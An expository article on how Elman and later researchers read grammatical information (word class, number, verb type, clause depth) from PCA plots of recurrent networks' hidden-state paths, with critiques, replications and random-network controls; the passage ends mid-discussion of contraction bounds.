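# Reading grammatical structure from the hidden-state paths of recurrent neural networks

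## Recurrent networks, hidden states and how a path is drawn

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its previous state back in at each step. For a sentence, the items are usually words. After each word, the network updates a list of numbers called its hidden state, and in the simplest designs this list is all it carries forward from the words so far. One can treat the list as the coordinates of a point in the network's state space, which has one dimension for each hidden unit. The points can be plotted on a sheet of paper if the network has two hidden units, but a network with 70 has a 70-dimensional state space. A five-word sentence produces five points, and the line that joins them in reading order is the sentence's trajectory, or path.

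Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, began to study such paths around 1990. Linguists describe a sentence with labels and trees, which might mark a word as a plural noun or show that one clause sits inside another. A hidden state is a list of numbers with no such labels. Elman asked whether a network trained only to predict the next word would still come to represent this grammatical information, and he looked for the answer in the shape and position of its paths. Researchers have since plotted such paths for larger networks and for ordinary text, and they disagree about how much the plots prove.

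### Predicting the next word

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a network on 10,000 sentences of two or three words ("woman smash plate"), which a program had generated from 29 nouns and verbs. Each word entered the network as a vector of 31 numbers, with a single 1 in a position Elman assigned at random and 0 everywhere else. He left two positions free for later use. Any two word vectors are at right angles and equally far apart, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "smash", and nothing in a word's vector marks it as a noun or a verb. The sentences followed one another without a break, and at each word the network had to produce the next word's vector. Backpropagation, a standard training procedure, then adjusted the network's connection weights to reduce the difference between this output and the actual next word.

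The network is trained without grammatical labels. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, counted this among the main attractions of the task, because a learner could observe both the inputs and the targets, and the experimenter does not have to decide in advance which grammatical categories are right. If the hidden states separate nouns from verbs, the separation must have come from the order of words in the training text or from the network's design. Testing for the effect of the design requires separate controls.

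No network can do this task perfectly, since many words can follow "woman". The best strategy is to give each possible next word an output in proportion to its probability. This makes the raw error a poor measure. Only one of the 31 target numbers is a 1, so a network that switches every output off has an error of 1.0. Elman's trained network reached 0.88, which looks like almost no progress. He therefore tested it against a different target. For each point in a sentence, he found all the sentences in the corpus that were identical up to that point and counted how often each word came next. The network's error against these frequencies was 0.053.

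Later networks usually produce probabilities directly. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, give the usual formula, known as the softmax:

p(next word is j) = exp(w_j · h_t) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h_t)

Here h_t is the hidden state after word number t, and w_j is a vector of learned output weights for word j. The earlier words enter the right-hand side only through h_t. So if a network's prediction correctly depends on whether the subject, six words back, was singular or plural, that information must be somewhere in the 70 or 150 numbers of the current state, which is why it makes sense to look there. But a state can also contain traces of earlier words that the output weights do not pass on to the prediction, so finding something in the state doesn't establish that the network uses it.

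### From one state to the next

Elman's design goes by the name of simple recurrent network, or SRN. After each word it copies the activations of its hidden units, one for one, onto a set of context units. At the next word the hidden units receive input from the new word and from these context units together:

h_t = f(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)

The vector x_t represents the current word with a single 1, and h_(t-1) is the previous state. Training sets the weight matrices W and U and the constant vector b. The function f squashes each number separately into a fixed range; Elman used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(-z)), which keeps every activation between 0 and 1. There is no previous state before the first word, so the context units start at 0.5. Only the connections that copy the hidden state into the context units have fixed weights. Training changes the weights in U, which connect the context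 units back to the hidden layer, and what the network retains from earlier words depends on them.

Because x_t contains a single 1, the product W x_t just picks out one column of W, the column that belongs to the current word. Write W_dogs for the column of "dogs". Then reading "dogs" applies this map to whatever state the network happens to be in:

F_dogs(h) = f(U h + W_dogs + b)

Every word in the vocabulary has such a map. The maps share U, b and f, and differ only in the column they add before the squashing. Reading "boys see dogs" from the starting state h_0 means computing F_dogs(F_see(F_boys(h_0))). The order of the maps matters, so "dogs see boys" generally ends in a different state. *Language as a dynamical system* (Elman, 1995) adopts Wiles and Bloesch's description of words as operators that act on the state, whereas traditional accounts treat words as the objects that grammatical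 rules operate on. A point labelled "dogs" on a plot is the state reached by reading "dogs" in one particular context, because the network stores no state for the word by itself. "Dogs" as a subject and "dogs" as an object will therefore generally be two different points.

An SRN recomputes every hidden unit at every word, which makes it hard to train the network to retain information over many words. The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit) address this with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the current word and its own previous state. An LSTM has a separate memory cell. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) give its update rule in *LSTM*. The cell's new content is its old content times a forget gate, plus a candidate value times an input gate, and an output gate controls how much of the cell reaches the rest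 of the network. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell keeps its value unchanged for as many words as necessary. (The original LSTM had no forget gate; adding one later allowed the network to reset itself.) The GRU, which Cho and colleagues introduced, has no separate cell and only two gates. Its update gate z sets each unit to z times its previous value plus (1 - z) times a candidate value, and its reset gate determines how much of the previous state goes into that candidate.

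An LSTM passes on two vectors at each step, the cell state and the hidden state, while an SRN or a GRU passes on only one, so anyone drawing an LSTM's path has to decide what to plot. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, built a tool for inspecting how these vectors change over a text. It accepts either vector, and they found the cell states easier to work with. But the next step depends on both, so two sentences can coincide on a plot of one vector and still diverge at the next word because they differ in the other.

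### The procedure, step by step

Nobody can look at a 70-dimensional space directly, and plotting single hidden units rarely helps because the relevant distinctions tend to be spread over many units. In 1990 Elman averaged each word's hidden states over all its contexts and arranged the averages in a tree by similarity. A year later he found such trees inadequate because they show which states are similar but give only an indirect picture of the space and de-emphasize the movement from state to state. He turned to principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that rotates the axes of a space so that the first axis points in the direction in which the data vary most, the second in the direction of most remaining variation, and so on.

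1. Train the network, then freeze its weights, so that each word's map stays the same from here on.
2. Run a large set of sentences through the network and save the hidden state after every word. Elman used the training set. The result is N vectors of k numbers each, where k is the number of hidden units.
3. Compute the average m of all N states and subtract it from each one. This centres the cloud of points on zero.
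4. Compute the covariance matrix, C = (1/N) Σ (h_i - m)(h_i - m)ᵀ. It is a table with k rows and k columns. The diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and every other entry records how far two units rise and fall together.
5. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v for which C v = λ v. They are at right angles to one another, and the number λ is the variance of the states along v. Rank the directions by λ; these are the principal components.
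6. Choose one, two or three components, take the sentences of interest, and compute the coordinate v · (h - m) of each state along each chosen component.
7. Plot the resulting points, label each with its word, and join them in reading order.

The sentences in step 2 determine the axes. The sentences in step 6 can be very few and quite different from those in step 2, and several of Elman's had never occurred in training. He sometimes plotted one component against position in the sentence and sometimes two components against each other. The analyst has the most freedom in step 6, since seventy components make 2,415 possible pairs. Elman found the depth of nesting by plotting the first component against the eleventh. PCA is also a linear method, as he pointed out, so it can give an incomplete picture where the network combines its directions non-linearly.

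The method has hardly changed since. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) projects the states of a small GRU with 16 hidden units onto their top principal components and labels each point with the word that produced it.

### Why sentences come in matched pairs

A state depends on every word so far, and a plot of two unrelated sentences will show two different paths for any number of reasons at once. Elman therefore compared sentences that were as alike as he could make them, for instance:

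- boy who boys chase chases boy
- boys who boys chase chase boy

The two sentences differ in the number of the main subject and, because English requires agreement, in the main verb. In between, both contain the same three words, "who boys chase". The network therefore applies the same three maps in the same order to two different starting states, so any gap that remains between the paths after these words must come from the first word. A gap at the first word is much weaker evidence of memory, because "boy" and "boys" are different input vectors and would put the network in different states even if it retained nothing. At the main verb, "chases" in one sentence and "chase" in the other, the inputs differ again, so a gap there could also come from the verb.

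With a single pair, the gap might reflect that the subject was plural, or only that it was the word "boys". To tell which, one needs to repeat the comparison with "girl" and "girls" and with "cat" and "cats", and check whether the gap points in the same direction every time.

### An example with four states

Suppose a network has two hidden units. The table gives its states after a noun and after a verb, both in a main clause and in a clause embedded in it. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

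| Word | Hidden state | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, main clause | (0, 0) | -2 | -0.5 |
| Verb, main clause | (4, 0) | 2 | -0.5 |
| Noun, embedded clause | (0, 1) | -2 | 0.5 |
| Verb, embedded clause | (4, 1) | 2 | 0.5 |

The average state is (2, 0.5). After centring, the first coordinate is always 2 or -2, so its variance is 4, and the second is always 0.5 or -0.5, so its variance is 0.25. The two coordinates do not vary together, so the covariance matrix has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its eigenvectors are the two original axes. The first component accounts for 4/4.25, or 94%, of the total variance and separates nouns from verbs. The second accounts for the remaining 6% and separates the main clause from the embedded one.

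On a plot of both components, each clause is a horizontal line from noun to verb, and the embedded clause runs parallel to the main clause, one unit higher. This is a displacement, meaning the same path in another part of the space. On a plot of the first component alone, the two lines coincide. Someone who kept only that component because it explains 94% of the variance would wrongly conclude that the network does not encode depth.

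In a real network, the axes would not line up with the units this neatly. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees gives each unit a variance of 2.125, with a covariance of 1.875 between them. Both units now respond to both word class and depth. The eigenvalues of the new covariance matrix are 2.125 ± 1.875, or 4 and 0.25 as before, so PCA recovers the two original directions.

Variance measures how far the states spread along a direction, which depends on the choice of sentences as well as on the network. If only one clause in ten were embedded, the variance along the depth axis would fall to 0.09 and its share to about 2%, with no change to the network. A direction with a small share can still be important for prediction, because the output weights can make up for the small spread. A weight of 8 on the depth axis changes a word's score between the two clauses by as much as a weight of 2 on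 the other axis changes it between noun and verb.

One remedy is to remove the large, uninteresting differences before looking. In the example, this means subtracting from each state the average for its word class, which is (0, 0.5) for nouns and (4, 0.5) for verbs. The first coordinate becomes 0 everywhere, and all the remaining variance reflects depth. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) reports a real case in networks that output repeated copies of a sequence of symbols. The symbol's identity dominates the leading components, and subtracting each symbol's mean state reveals the number of output steps remaining.

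### Fixed points, contraction and eigenvalues

A plot shows where the state went. To explain why it went there, and how long a difference between two sentences will last, researchers use ideas from dynamical systems theory, which studies anything whose next state depends on its present one. The technical report *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995) applies these ideas to a recurrent network with two hidden units, comparing the state to a ball on a landscape of hills and valleys, with a different landscape for each input symbol. Researchers can study one landscape by holding the input constant, as though the network read the same word repeatedly, and following the state.

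Suppose a network has a single hidden unit, and reading a certain word changes its state from h to F(h) = 0.5h + 1. If the state starts at 6 and the network reads that word repeatedly, the next values are 4, 3 and 2.5, approaching 2. Since F(2) = 2, the word leaves a state of 2 unchanged. Such a state is called a fixed point, and this one is also an attractor because nearby states move towards it.

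The map is also a contraction, meaning that each step shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed proportion. If one copy of the unit starts at 0 and another at 6, the distance between them goes from 6 to 3 to 1.5. For sentences this amounts to forgetting, because the difference between two histories fades as the same words follow both. The map F(h) = 2h - 2 also has its fixed point at 2, but it expands distances, so the fixed point repels nearby states. A state that starts at 2.1 moves to 2.2, 2.4 and then 2.8.

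Real hidden units apply a squashing function, which makes their maps curved, so a map can expand in one place and contract in another. Linearisation replaces the map near a fixed point with the straight line that has the same slope there. For example, the map F(h) = tanh(2h), where tanh is a squashing function with values between -1 and 1, has fixed points at 0 and at roughly 0.96 and -0.96. The slope at 0 is 2, so small deviations double at each step and the point repels. The slope at each outer point is about 0.17, so small deviations there shrink to about a sixth at each step. Starting from 0.1, the unit passes through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 as it approaches 0.96, and starting from -0.1 it approaches -0.96. A unit like this can hold a two-way distinction, such as singular against plural, as long as the input stays the same.

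These slopes are eigenvalues, the factors by which small deviations from a fixed point are multiplied at each step along a given direction. With one unit there is only one direction, so the slope is the only eigenvalue. With k units the slopes form a matrix J (for an SRN, this is U with each row multiplied by the slope of f at that unit), and the eigenvectors of J are the directions d for which J d = λ d, where λ is the eigenvalue. Deviations along a direction shrink if its eigenvalue is between -1 and 1 and grow if it is outside that range. A negative eigenvalue also makes the state jump from one side of the fixed point to the other at each step. If deviations shrink along some directions and grow along others, the fixed point is a saddle.

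PCA also has eigenvalues, but they belong to the covariance matrix and measure the variance along each component. A direction can have a large variance and a small dynamical eigenvalue, or the reverse. From here on, "eigenvalue" means the factor of growth or shrinkage, and "variance" means the PCA quantity.

The factor gives a rough idea of how long a matched pair will stay apart. In one dimension, an eigenvalue of 0.5 leaves an eighth of the gap after three words, and an eigenvalue of 0.95 leaves 86%. Similarly, when a GRU's update gate z is 0.95, a unit directly carries over 95% of any deviation from one word to the next. The calculation is harder with several units and a different word at each step, because each word has its own map, and one map may shrink a direction that another preserves.

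A path through a real sentence seldom comes to rest at a fixed point, but the point can still explain the path. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) examines networks trained to imitate a process that switches at random between a few unobserved states. Without input, these networks have a single attracting fixed point. Random input keeps pushing the network's hidden state away from that point, and the hidden state then circles in closed orbits whose radius grows with the variance of the input.

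## Elman's experiments: word category, number, verb type and clause depth

### The cluster tree of 1990

Elman generated his short sentences in 1990 with a program that filled in templates. One template consisted of a human noun, a verb of eating and a food noun ("man eat cookie"), and another of an aggressor, a verb of destruction and something fragile ("dragon smash plate"). The program had 13 such word classes, and a word could belong to more than one. The network had 150 hidden units and never received the class labels.

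After six passes through the corpus, Elman froze the weights, ran the sentences through once more and saved over 27,000 hidden states. He built his tree of word averages by hierarchical clustering, which joins similar items into groups, then joins the groups into a single tree. The tree's main fork separated verbs from nouns. The verbs split into those that need a direct object, those that can take one and those that never do. The nouns divided into animates and inanimates, the animates into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small ones. The inanimates had separate branches for breakable things, edible things and nouns that can be the subject of a verb with no agent, as in "rock move".

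"Animate" is the analyst's name for a branch of words that occur in similar places in sentences. The network had no contact with the things that words refer to, such as mice or cookies, and the psychologist Jay McClelland compared its task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

In a footnote, Elman reports Tony Plate's warning that averaging could produce such a tree without any learning. Each state contains a trace of the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow the same words. For example, "cat" and "mouse" come after "chase", while "cookie" and "bread" come after "eat". The average state for "cat" will therefore resemble the average for "mouse" even if the network has learned nothing about either. To check, Elman clustered the individual states without averaging. He found the same branches, except that each word's branch divided into its separate occurrences,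 and no occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch. So averaging did not create the tree, but this test doesn't show how much of it would appear in an untrained network. Every word has its own input weights from the start, and these already make the states for its occurrences more similar.

Elman also replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", in a fresh set of 10,000 sentences, which the network read without further training. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held, beside the human nouns. Because the network had never been trained on the vector for "zog", this placement must have come from the preceding states. Elman compares this to a listener who guesses a new word's category from where it occurs. But the tree again used averages, here over the contexts of "man", which is the problem Plate had warned about, so this test adds less than the check on individual states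 did.

The finer branches of that second tree grouped occurrences of a word by their position in the sentence, a pattern that the averages had hidden. With some exceptions, occurrences of "boy" at the beginning of a sentence clustered together, and so did those at the end. "Girl" showed the same arrangement, so the step from an initial "boy" to a final one resembled the step from an initial "girl" to a final one. This was a hint of the displacements that Elman would find a year later for whole clauses.

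### From clusters to paths

A cluster tree shows little about how the network moves from one state to another. At the end of the 1990 paper, Elman already wrote that he would like to know what the trajectories between states look like and what sort of attractors develop.

Elman gave a further reason from grammar in 1991, using three sentences: "The boy broke the window", "The rock broke the window" and "The window broke". "Window" is a noun in all three but the subject only in the last. The subjects also have different roles, since the boy acts, the rock is an instrument and the window undergoes the event. A tree of averages can show that "window" is a noun, which is true in every context, but not that it is the subject of a particular sentence, because averaging over contexts removes that information.

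Elman also thought that where the network can go from a state may matter more than what the state resembles. On this view, knowledge of grammar lies partly in the movements between states, and he compared words to the numbers dialed into a combination lock. The sentences in his 1990 experiments had only one clause each, so he needed a richer language to study these movements through nested clauses.

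### A grammar with relative clauses

The language of the 1991 study has four rules, apart from the lists of words:

| Unit | What it can consist of |
|---|---|
| Sentence | a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop |
| Noun phrase | a name, a noun, or a noun with a relative clause |
| Verb phrase | a verb, with or without a noun phrase after it |
| Relative clause | "who" and a verb phrase, or "who", a noun phrase and a verb phrase |

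The language has eight nouns ("boy", "girl", "cat", "dog" and their plurals), twelve verbs ("chase", "feed", "see", "hear", "walk", "live" and their singular forms in -s), the word "who" and the full stop. The rules also allow the names "John" and "Mary", which Elman leaves out of his list. He gives the total as 23 items, but it is 22 without the names and 24 with them. The language has no articles, so its sentences sound clipped.

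A noun phrase can contain a relative clause, and a relative clause can contain another noun phrase, so the rules allow nesting to any depth. For example, they generate "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", in which dogs chase the girls, the girls see the boys, and the boys hear.

Two further requirements make the task hard. A verb must agree with its subject in number, and verbs differ in whether they take an object. "Chase" and "feed" require one, "see" and "hear" can take one, and "walk" and "live" cannot. In a simple sentence both requirements concern neighbouring words, but a relative clause can separate those words. In "dog who cat chases sees girl", the object of "chases" is "dog", three words earlier, and a noun after "chases" would be an error. In "dog who boys feed sees girl", the verb "sees" is singular although the noun and verb just before it are both plural. A network that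 had learned only which words tend to be neighbours would make errors in both places.

### Training and prediction

The network had 70 hidden units, with a layer of ten units between the input and the hidden layer and another layer of ten between the hidden layer and the output. Each word still contributes a fixed set of numbers to the hidden layer's input, so the account of words as maps applies here too. In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997), who tried to replicate parts of Elman's work, count 6,936 trainable weights in this design, of which 4,900 connect the 70 context units to the 70 hidden units.

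Elman trained the network in four phases. In each phase, the network read a new set of 10,000 sentences five times. The sentence lengths below count the full stop as a word.

| Phase | Sentences with relative clauses | Mean length | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.46 | 4 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.92 | 13 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.38 | 13 |
| 4 | 75% | 6.02 | 16 |

Elman then froze the weights and tested the network on new sentences of the same kind as in the last phase of training. As in 1990, he compared its outputs with the frequencies of the possible next words, given the sentence so far. The error was 0.177, against 12.45 before training and 1.92 for a network that activates all its outputs equally. The mean cosine of the angle between the output and frequency vectors was 0.852, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

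Rohde and Plaut believe that Elman's error of 0.177 is a city-block distance, the sum of the absolute differences between output and target over all 26 output units. Elman's other two figures support this reading. Rohde and Plaut report that he started with weights no larger than 0.001, so every output would have been close to 0.5, and the city-block distance from 26 such outputs to any set of probabilities is between 12 and 13. An output of 1/26 on every unit is 1.92 away from a target in which one word is certain. If they are right, the trained network's 26 outputs together differed from their targets by about 0.18 on average, and the largest possible difference between two sets of probabilities is 2.

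The target itself was unreliable, though, because a long sentence may occur only once in a corpus, and counting then gives a probability of 1 to whichever word came next. Rohde and Plaut tested this method with about 250,000 sentences from a similar grammar whose true probabilities they could calculate. The counted frequencies had a mean cosine of 0.934 with the true probabilities, while their best networks' predictions reached 0.992. So errors in Elman's target may explain some of the gap between his network's 0.852 and a perfect score.

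After "boy", the network activated "who" and singular verbs of all three types. After "boys", it activated "who" and plural verbs. It predicted a full stop after "boy lives", a noun after "boy chases", and either after "boy sees".

Elman then followed the network's predictions word by word through "boys who Mary chases feed cats". After "boys who Mary", the network correctly predicted a verb that takes an object, since "boys" is the object of that verb. After "chases", it predicted another verb and no noun, so it had in some way encoded that "chases" already had its object. It also predicted the right number for this verb. Elman writes that the predicted verb is "in the singular in order to agree with the first noun", but "singular" must be a slip. The first noun is "boys", so the verb must be plural, as "feed" is, and Elman calls the prediction correct in an example meant to show agreement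 with "boys".

Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993) reported that the network failed when trained on the full mixture of sentences from the beginning, but succeeded when it "started small", with either simple sentences or a limited memory. He suggested that children's limited memory may help them learn language for the same reason. Rohde and Plaut found no such benefit in 240 training runs on six versions of a similar grammar, where starting with the full language gave equal or better results. Their *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999) also challenged the view that children need innate constraints to learn a language without explicit correction. When they used settings close to Elman's, their networks learned poorly in either order, so the settings may have contributed more to his failed runs than the order of the sentences did.

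### Ten sentences from one network

The correct predictions show that the hidden state contains the subject's number and the verb's requirements. Elman examined the paths to find where in the state space this information is encoded.

Elman's evidence is limited to ten different sentences, run through one trained network and described along five of its 70 components. He identifies the three simplest sentences as part of the training data. Every noun in the ten sentences is "boy" or "boys". He found the five components by searching for ones that showed a grammatical distinction, and he gives no estimate of how often such a search would succeed by chance. His readings may still be right, but each needs an argument for taking the plot at face value, and some have a better argument than others.

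### The subject's number on component 2

The first pair of sentences was "boys hear boys" and "boy hears boys". Along component 2, the paths are slightly apart at the first noun and together again after the verb. A possible reason is that the verb has to agree with the subject and nothing after the verb does, so the network no longer needs the subject's number from that point on.

The second pair was "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which had occurred in training. The paths stayed apart through "who boys chase" and converged at the main verb. Because those three words are the same in both sentences, the gap over them can only come from the first noun.

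The plot supports roughly what Elman claims, that component 2 marks the number of the main subject for as long as it is needed. The two paths stay apart at the embedded subject, "boys", which is plural in both sentences, so the component doesn't seem to be just following the number of the most recent noun. Nor does it seem to follow the number of the current word, because the paths meet at the main verb, where one sentence has "chases" and the other "chase". Elman could have made the case stronger by repeating the comparison with a singular noun inside the relative clause.

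The convergence concerns only one component. The full states very likely still differ in the other 69 directions, since the network has just read two different verbs.

The network must also keep track of the embedded subject's number. After "boy who boys", it needs a plural verb for the relative clause and then a singular one for the main clause. Elman does not name a component that holds the embedded subject's number, but he points out that information about number and verbs has to be specific to a clause, so the network needs some way to represent which clause it is in.

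### Noun roles and verb types on components 1, 3 and 4

To compare verb types, Elman used "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy", and plotted component 1 horizontally against component 3 vertically. The verbs lie on the left of the plot and the nouns on the right, with subject nouns at the upper right and object nouns below them. The three verbs lie along a diagonal from top left to bottom right, which Elman interprets as an ordering by what each verb requires. He also describes component 4, without plotting it, as separating nouns from verbs but not subjects from objects.

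The separation of subjects from objects is the more informative result because the input word is the same in both cases, so only the preceding state can account for the difference. It shows that the hidden state carries information about context that the 1990 averages could not reveal. It is less clear whether this information is grammatical role. In these three sentences the subject is always the first word and any object is the third, directly after a verb, so position alone would give the same plot. Relative clauses could separate the two explanations, since the first word of "boys who Mary chases feed cats" is the subject of "feed" and the object of "chases".

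The verbs raise a different problem because "walks", "sees" and "chases" are different inputs, which will generally produce different points whether or not the network has classified them. If the diagonal represents verb type, "lives" should land near "walks", "hears" near "sees" and "feeds" near "chases", but the plot has only one verb of each type. The network's predictions show that it learned what may follow each type of verb, so the state must contain the distinction somewhere. Only three points support the further claim that the distinction lies along this diagonal.

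### Clauses as displaced copies on components 1 and 11

To study nesting, Elman followed four sentences that use the same noun and the same verb throughout:

- boy chases boy
- boy chases boy who chases boy
- boy who chases boy chases boy
- boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy

The network had seen only the first of these sentences in training. On a plot of component 1 against component 11, this sentence's subject noun is at the lower left, its verb is above and further left, and its object noun is near the top in the middle. In the longer sentences, the words of the main clause trace roughly the same shape, and the words of the relative clause trace a copy shifted to the left and slightly down. In the fourth sentence, the second relative clause traces another copy in a different place. Elman found this pattern in all sentences of the same grammatical form and concluded that the displacement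 gives the network a systematic way to encode the depth of nesting.

In an ideal case, one could write the state as

h(role, n) = p(role) + n·d

where p(role) is the main-clause state for a subject, verb or object, n is the depth of nesting and d is the displacement for one level. The four invented states in the worked example above fit this formula exactly. Elman's network fits it only loosely. The position of a relative clause also depends on which noun it modifies, since a clause that modifies the subject lies nearer to the subject and one that modifies the object nearer to the object. The formula cannot hold for every depth in any case. Each hidden unit has an activation between 0 and 1, so a network that kept adding the same d would soon run out of room.

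Component 1 also reflects more than one distinction. Verbs lie to the left of nouns, and deeper clauses lie to the left of shallower ones, so a position far to the left could indicate a verb or a deeper clause. Telling them apart requires a second component, and Elman notes that other components also distinguish nouns from verbs. This overlap is common in distributed representations and doesn't undermine his reading, but it shows why a search for a single "depth unit" would probably fail.

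The third sentence, "boy who chases boy chases boy", suggests that depth displaces the copies, rather than a steady drift in the states as a sentence gets longer. Its relative clause comes in the middle, and the main verb comes two words after the embedded verb. With a steady drift, the main verb should be displaced further than the embedded one, but the path returns to the shape of the main clause.

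Another possibility is that each "who" leaves a trace that fades over the next few words, which would displace the words of a relative clause and then let the path return. The third and fourth sentences both contain "who chases boy". In the third, a verb follows and the path returns to the main clause, so the trace must have largely faded by then. In the fourth, a second "who" follows at the same distance from the first. If the trace had largely faded there too, the second relative clause should overlap the first, but it does not. A fading trace is therefore hard to fit to both sentences, unless the rate of fading depends on the words that follow. The comparison is only qualitative, because Elman plots the paths without measuring how far each clause moved. Clause depth is still the best supported of his interpretations, because the same words lead to two different places depending on whether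 the next word closes the clause or opens another.

### Why centre-embedded sentences suffer more

The encoding of depth degraded after about three levels. Elman's explanation is that the number of hidden units and their numerical precision limit how many displaced copies the network can keep distinct. The predictions suffered more for some kinds of sentence than for others.

A centre-embedded sentence interrupts one clause with another and then returns to the first. In "boys who girl who dogs chase sees hear", which the grammar allows, three subjects still need verbs when the network has read "dogs". The verbs arrive in reverse order: "chase" for "dogs", "sees" for "girl" and "hear" for "boys". After "chase", the network should predict a singular verb, because the next verb belongs to "girl". If its hidden states don't distinguish the depth of the clause about the girl from that of the main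 clause, it can't reliably tell whether the next verb belongs to "girl" or "boys", and it may predict a plural verb.

In a right-branching sentence, such as "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", each clause is complete except for the relative clause attached to its last noun. The network never has to go back. After each of the later occurrences of "boy", the sentence can either end or continue with "who", and this is equally true at depth one and depth five. If the states for two depths coincide, the predictions are no worse. (Elman's text refers at this point to centre-embedded sentences "9c and 9d", which do not fit; he appears to mean the pair with "who boys chase".)

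Rohde and Plaut's networks showed a similar limit in their predictions. They were nearly perfect on sentences with up to one relative clause, did quite well with two, and did considerably worse with three or four. Because Rohde and Plaut had matched the average sentence lengths of Elman's corpora, fewer than 5% of the sentences in their most complex corpora had more than nine words, which gave the networks little practice with deep nesting. Elman's network had similar training data, so its limit of about three levels may have come from its training as much as from the precision of its states.

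### Differences the task does not require

In right-branching sentences, Elman's network put the second relative clause in a different place from the first, which complicates all the readings above. The network never returns to an earlier clause in such a sentence, so it could predict equally well if every relative clause followed the same path. Other researchers had found the same sensitivity in networks trained on sequences from finite-state automata, which kept traces of how they had reached a state even when that history did not affect the prediction. Elman concluded that such networks can behave as if context were irrelevant while their hidden states remain sensitive to it.

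Each reading needs evidence, beyond the plot, that the network uses the difference. The predictions provide this evidence for the subject's number, because the network needs the number to predict the correct verb. For depth in right-branching sentences there is no such evidence, because the predictions would be the same without information about depth. The fourth sentence shows repeated displacement most clearly, but the displacement there has no demonstrated function. Depth does have a function in centre-embedded sentences, though their plots include only one level of nesting.

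PCA is linear, which Elman gives as a limit, so it can hide a distinction that the network uses. Suppose the network predicted a plural verb when two components had the same sign and a singular verb when their signs differed. Neither component alone would distinguish singular from plural, so an analyst who examined them one at a time would miss a distinction that the network used at every verb.

Elman acknowledges that he had not measured the network's memory capacity and had tested its ability to generalise only in a limited way. The grammar includes only a small part of English syntax and does not represent meaning. He adds that the mechanism he found need not be the one human listeners use.

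### A thousand sentences on three axes

Two years later, Elman published a broader view of the state space. He ran 1,000 randomly chosen sentences through a successfully trained network and plotted every state on three axes, two that together encode depth and one that encodes number. He made the same kind of plot for a network that had failed to learn the language because it was trained on the full mixture of sentences from the start. The successful network's states fell into clearly organised regions, while the failed network's states were more scattered and lacked the sharp distinctions for number, verb type and depth.

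This goes some way towards answering the worry about ten hand-picked sentences, since organisation on this scale can't be an accident of a few examples. The comparison with a failed network is also useful, because both networks had had a great deal of training on words from the same vocabulary, and only the one that predicted well had the orderly space. It is still a comparison by eye between two networks. (Elman adds, in a single remark, that the states of a network before training have no discernible structure.)

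Elman reports that he repeated the training several times, with different starting weights, learning settings and architectures, and that staged training succeeded and unstaged training failed each time. But the error and cosine he gives in 1993 are the same as in 1991 (0.177 and 0.852), and the individual paths are the earlier ones with clearer captions. He shows no paths from a separately trained network. In such a network, number probably would not fall on component 2 again, or depth on components 1 and 11, because components are ranked by variance. If the readings are right, though, another network that had learned the same language should have some direction that keeps the subject's number until the main verb, and some displacement that separates one clause from the next.

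## Controls: untrained networks, chosen axes and repeated training

Order in a plot of a network's hidden states can come from training, but it can also come from the network's design, its starting weights, the statistical method used to draw the path, or the analyst's choice of axes. Elman's plots do not separate these sources. A simple first control is to draw the same kind of plot for an untrained network.

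### Clusters in a random network

In the late 1980s, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained an SRN to predict the next letter in strings from the Reber grammar, which psychologists had used to study implicit learning. The grammar is a finite-state automaton, a machine with a few discrete states and a rule for moving between them on each letter. The trained network's hidden states formed clusters, which the researchers attributed to the training.

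In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) ran the same strings, every Reber string of up to eight letters, through a network with random weights. The network had two hidden units, so he could plot its states directly. He drew the weights and constants in the maps for the grammar's five letters from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and did not train them. The states formed clusters, and his cluster tree grouped the strings by their last two letters.

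In the Reber grammar, the last two letters determine which state the automaton is in. For example, an X after a T or an S leads to one state, and an X after another X leads to a different one. A network that groups strings by their last two letters will therefore group them by automaton state, and its cluster tree will look as though the network had learned the grammar. Servan-Schreiber and his colleagues published a tree made before training, in which the hidden states already clustered by the most recent letter.

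The random network did not separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. When Kolen fed it letters in random order, the resulting cloud of states looked much like the cloud from valid strings. He suggested that training mainly adjusts the connections from the hidden state to the output, since an output layer can always attach the right labels to clusters that are already there. (He also used these results to criticise the extraction of automata from trained networks.)

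### Why shared endings bring states together

Suppose that every word's map is a contraction, with a factor C below 1:

|F_w(x) - F_w(y)| ≤ C |x - y|

Two different histories have put the network in states x and y, and the same k words now follow both. Each word multiplies the gap by C at most, so the final gap is no larger than C^k |x - y|. No two states can be further apart than the diameter D of the state space, which gives

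gap after k shared words ≤ C^k D

If C is 0.5, three shared words bring the states from any two histories within an eighth of the diameter D of each other. With 70 logistic units, D is the square root of 70, about 8.4, and seven shared words bring the states within 0.07 of each other.

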